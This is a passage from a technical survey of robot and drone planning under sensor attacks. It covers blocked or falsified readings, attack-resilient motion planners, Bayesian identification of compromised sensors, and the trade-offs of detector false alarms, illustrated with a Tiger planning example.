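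The defender's belief is a set of possible states without probabilities. The defender updates it much as Sun and Zheng's agent does, except that a blocked reading rules out no states. The algorithm works on pairs of a true state and a belief. It repeatedly discards pairs from which the defender might get stuck, and keeps an action only if it is safe for every state in the belief. The defender then randomizes among the remaining actions. The number of possible beliefs doubles with each additional state, and Udupa and colleagues show the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case.

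In their eight-state example, the defender leaves one state and may arrive in any of four others. In one of these, one action leads to the goal and another to a trap, while in a second state their effects are reversed, so the defender has to tell the two states apart before it acts. Without an attacker, three of its four possible queries are good enough. If the attacker can block one of two particular sensors, the defender must avoid the query that relies on both, but it can still win with either of the other two good queries. If the attacker can block any one sensor, no strategy is certain to succeed from that starting state.

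A planner unaware of an attacker can mistake blocked readings for random sensor failures. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (2021) examines a robot that makes this mistake. Such a robot may rely on repeating a query until it gets an answer, but the attacker can block every attempt.

The guarantee depends on the generous assumptions that the attacker can block readings but not falsify them, and that the defender knows which readings are missing. Under these assumptions, the belief always includes the true state. A single false reading could remove it, so the method does not protect against deceptive kernels unless something else first identifies the sensors giving false readings and switches them off.

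*A Stochastic Approach for Attack Resilient UAV Motion Planning* (Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner for a drone with several position sensors, of which all but one may be compromised. When the sensors disagree, the planner gives each reported position a weight and chooses the movement with the best weighted average result. An earlier version, in *A Markovian Approach for Attack Resilient Control of Mobile Robotic Systems* (Bezzo, Du and colleagues), sets each position's weight to the fraction of sensors that report it. If two sensors report one cell and a third reports another, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

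Two compromised sensors can outweigh an uncompromised one, so the weights alone do not protect the drone. A large penalty for dangerous cells keeps it safe by making the planner reject any movement that might enter one from any of the reported positions, one of which is always correct. The planner keeps no record of which sensor was wrong before, so it can't learn to ignore a sensor that is repeatedly wrong.

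### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to stop using the sensor. In Tiger, that means opening a door without listening, which is better than trusting random or inverted growls. If the growls are inverted, reversing them would earn more reward, but ignoring the sensor is safer when the planner has detected a fault without identifying its type.

A moving robot can't ignore all its observations for long. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tests several responses on a simulated cart that balances a pole using a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. Its method estimates the probability that each sensor is compromised, and updates these probabilities using alarms from a detector and a map of which sensors feed which parts of the position estimate. It then disables the suspected sensors and recalculates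 recent estimates without them.

When it is unclear whether a sensor is reliable, the method can also test it by pushing the cart. It predicts what will happen next with and without the sensor's readings, and chooses the push that makes the two predictions differ most. This works only if the effect of a push depends on the state, as it does for a tilting pole; otherwise the push would change both predictions equally. The test is worthwhile when the probability that the sensor is corrupted is neither high nor low, because the result could then change the planner's decision about the sensor.

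The attacks added fixed errors to the readings. In all but the shortest attack, every rival method dropped the pole in all 50 simulations. The rivals included three versions of Duran-Martin and colleagues' filter, which gives surprising readings less weight, and a method that ignored all sensors during the attack. Both approaches fall back on predicted motion, which drifts from the true motion. Andersson and Dán's method failed much less often because it kept using the good sensors, and it did not increase the control error without an attack.

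The version that never probed also beat all the rivals, so most of the benefit comes from identifying the bad sensors. Probing helped mainly when the attacker compromised several sensors. However, these attackers did not try to avoid detection, and an illusory attack might never have triggered the first alarm.

If a safe action exists, the planner can fall back on it. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a car parking at the side of the road. A Tiger planner that can walk away for a return of 0 has the same option, but an aircraft in flight does not.

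### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the Tiger planner checks growls in blocks of 22 pairs and raises an alarm if the two growls disagree in at least 11 pairs. This test detects the random kernel in 58% of attacked blocks and gives a false alarm in 1.2% of unaltered ones. If only one block in 1,000 is attacked, about 95% of the alarms are false.

Whether the planner should act on such an alarm depends on its fallback. If it can walk away, doing so gains 9 per game when the growls are random and loses 6.4 when they are genuine, so acting on the alarm is worthwhile if at least one block in 70 is under attack. If it can only guess, it gains 4 or loses 11.4, and attacks have to affect about one block in 19. A designer without a good fallback should therefore set a higher threshold, which means the detector will miss more attacks.

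DEXTER's stated false-alarm rate may also be too low. Its cumulative rule resets the sum to zero whenever the sum turns negative, but the published procedure for choosing the threshold omits this reset. The false-alarm rate for an uncorrupted sensor can therefore exceed the intended limit of 1%.

An attacker can exploit a detector by deliberately triggering it. In the Tiger example, an unaltered block averages between five and six disagreements. Reversing the second growl in five or six agreeing pairs usually sets off the alarm. If the planner then permanently abandons the microphone and walks away from every game, it loses 6.4 per game without further tampering. Retesting the microphone with the tiger in a known position would limit the loss.

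When a system uses several sensors, an attack on one can make another appear unreliable. In one of the cart experiments, the version without probing kept treating the wheel encoder as suspect after the attack on the encoder had ended, because the motion sensor was still under attack and both sensors feed the same velocity estimate.

Too much caution can also stop a planner from acting. In one simulation by Bezzo and colleagues, a penalty of 10¹⁸ for dangerous cells kept the drone safe but left it stuck short of its goal. An attacker who only wanted to stop the flight would have succeeded. Spoofers who broadcast airport positions probably exploit a similar weakness in consumer drones.
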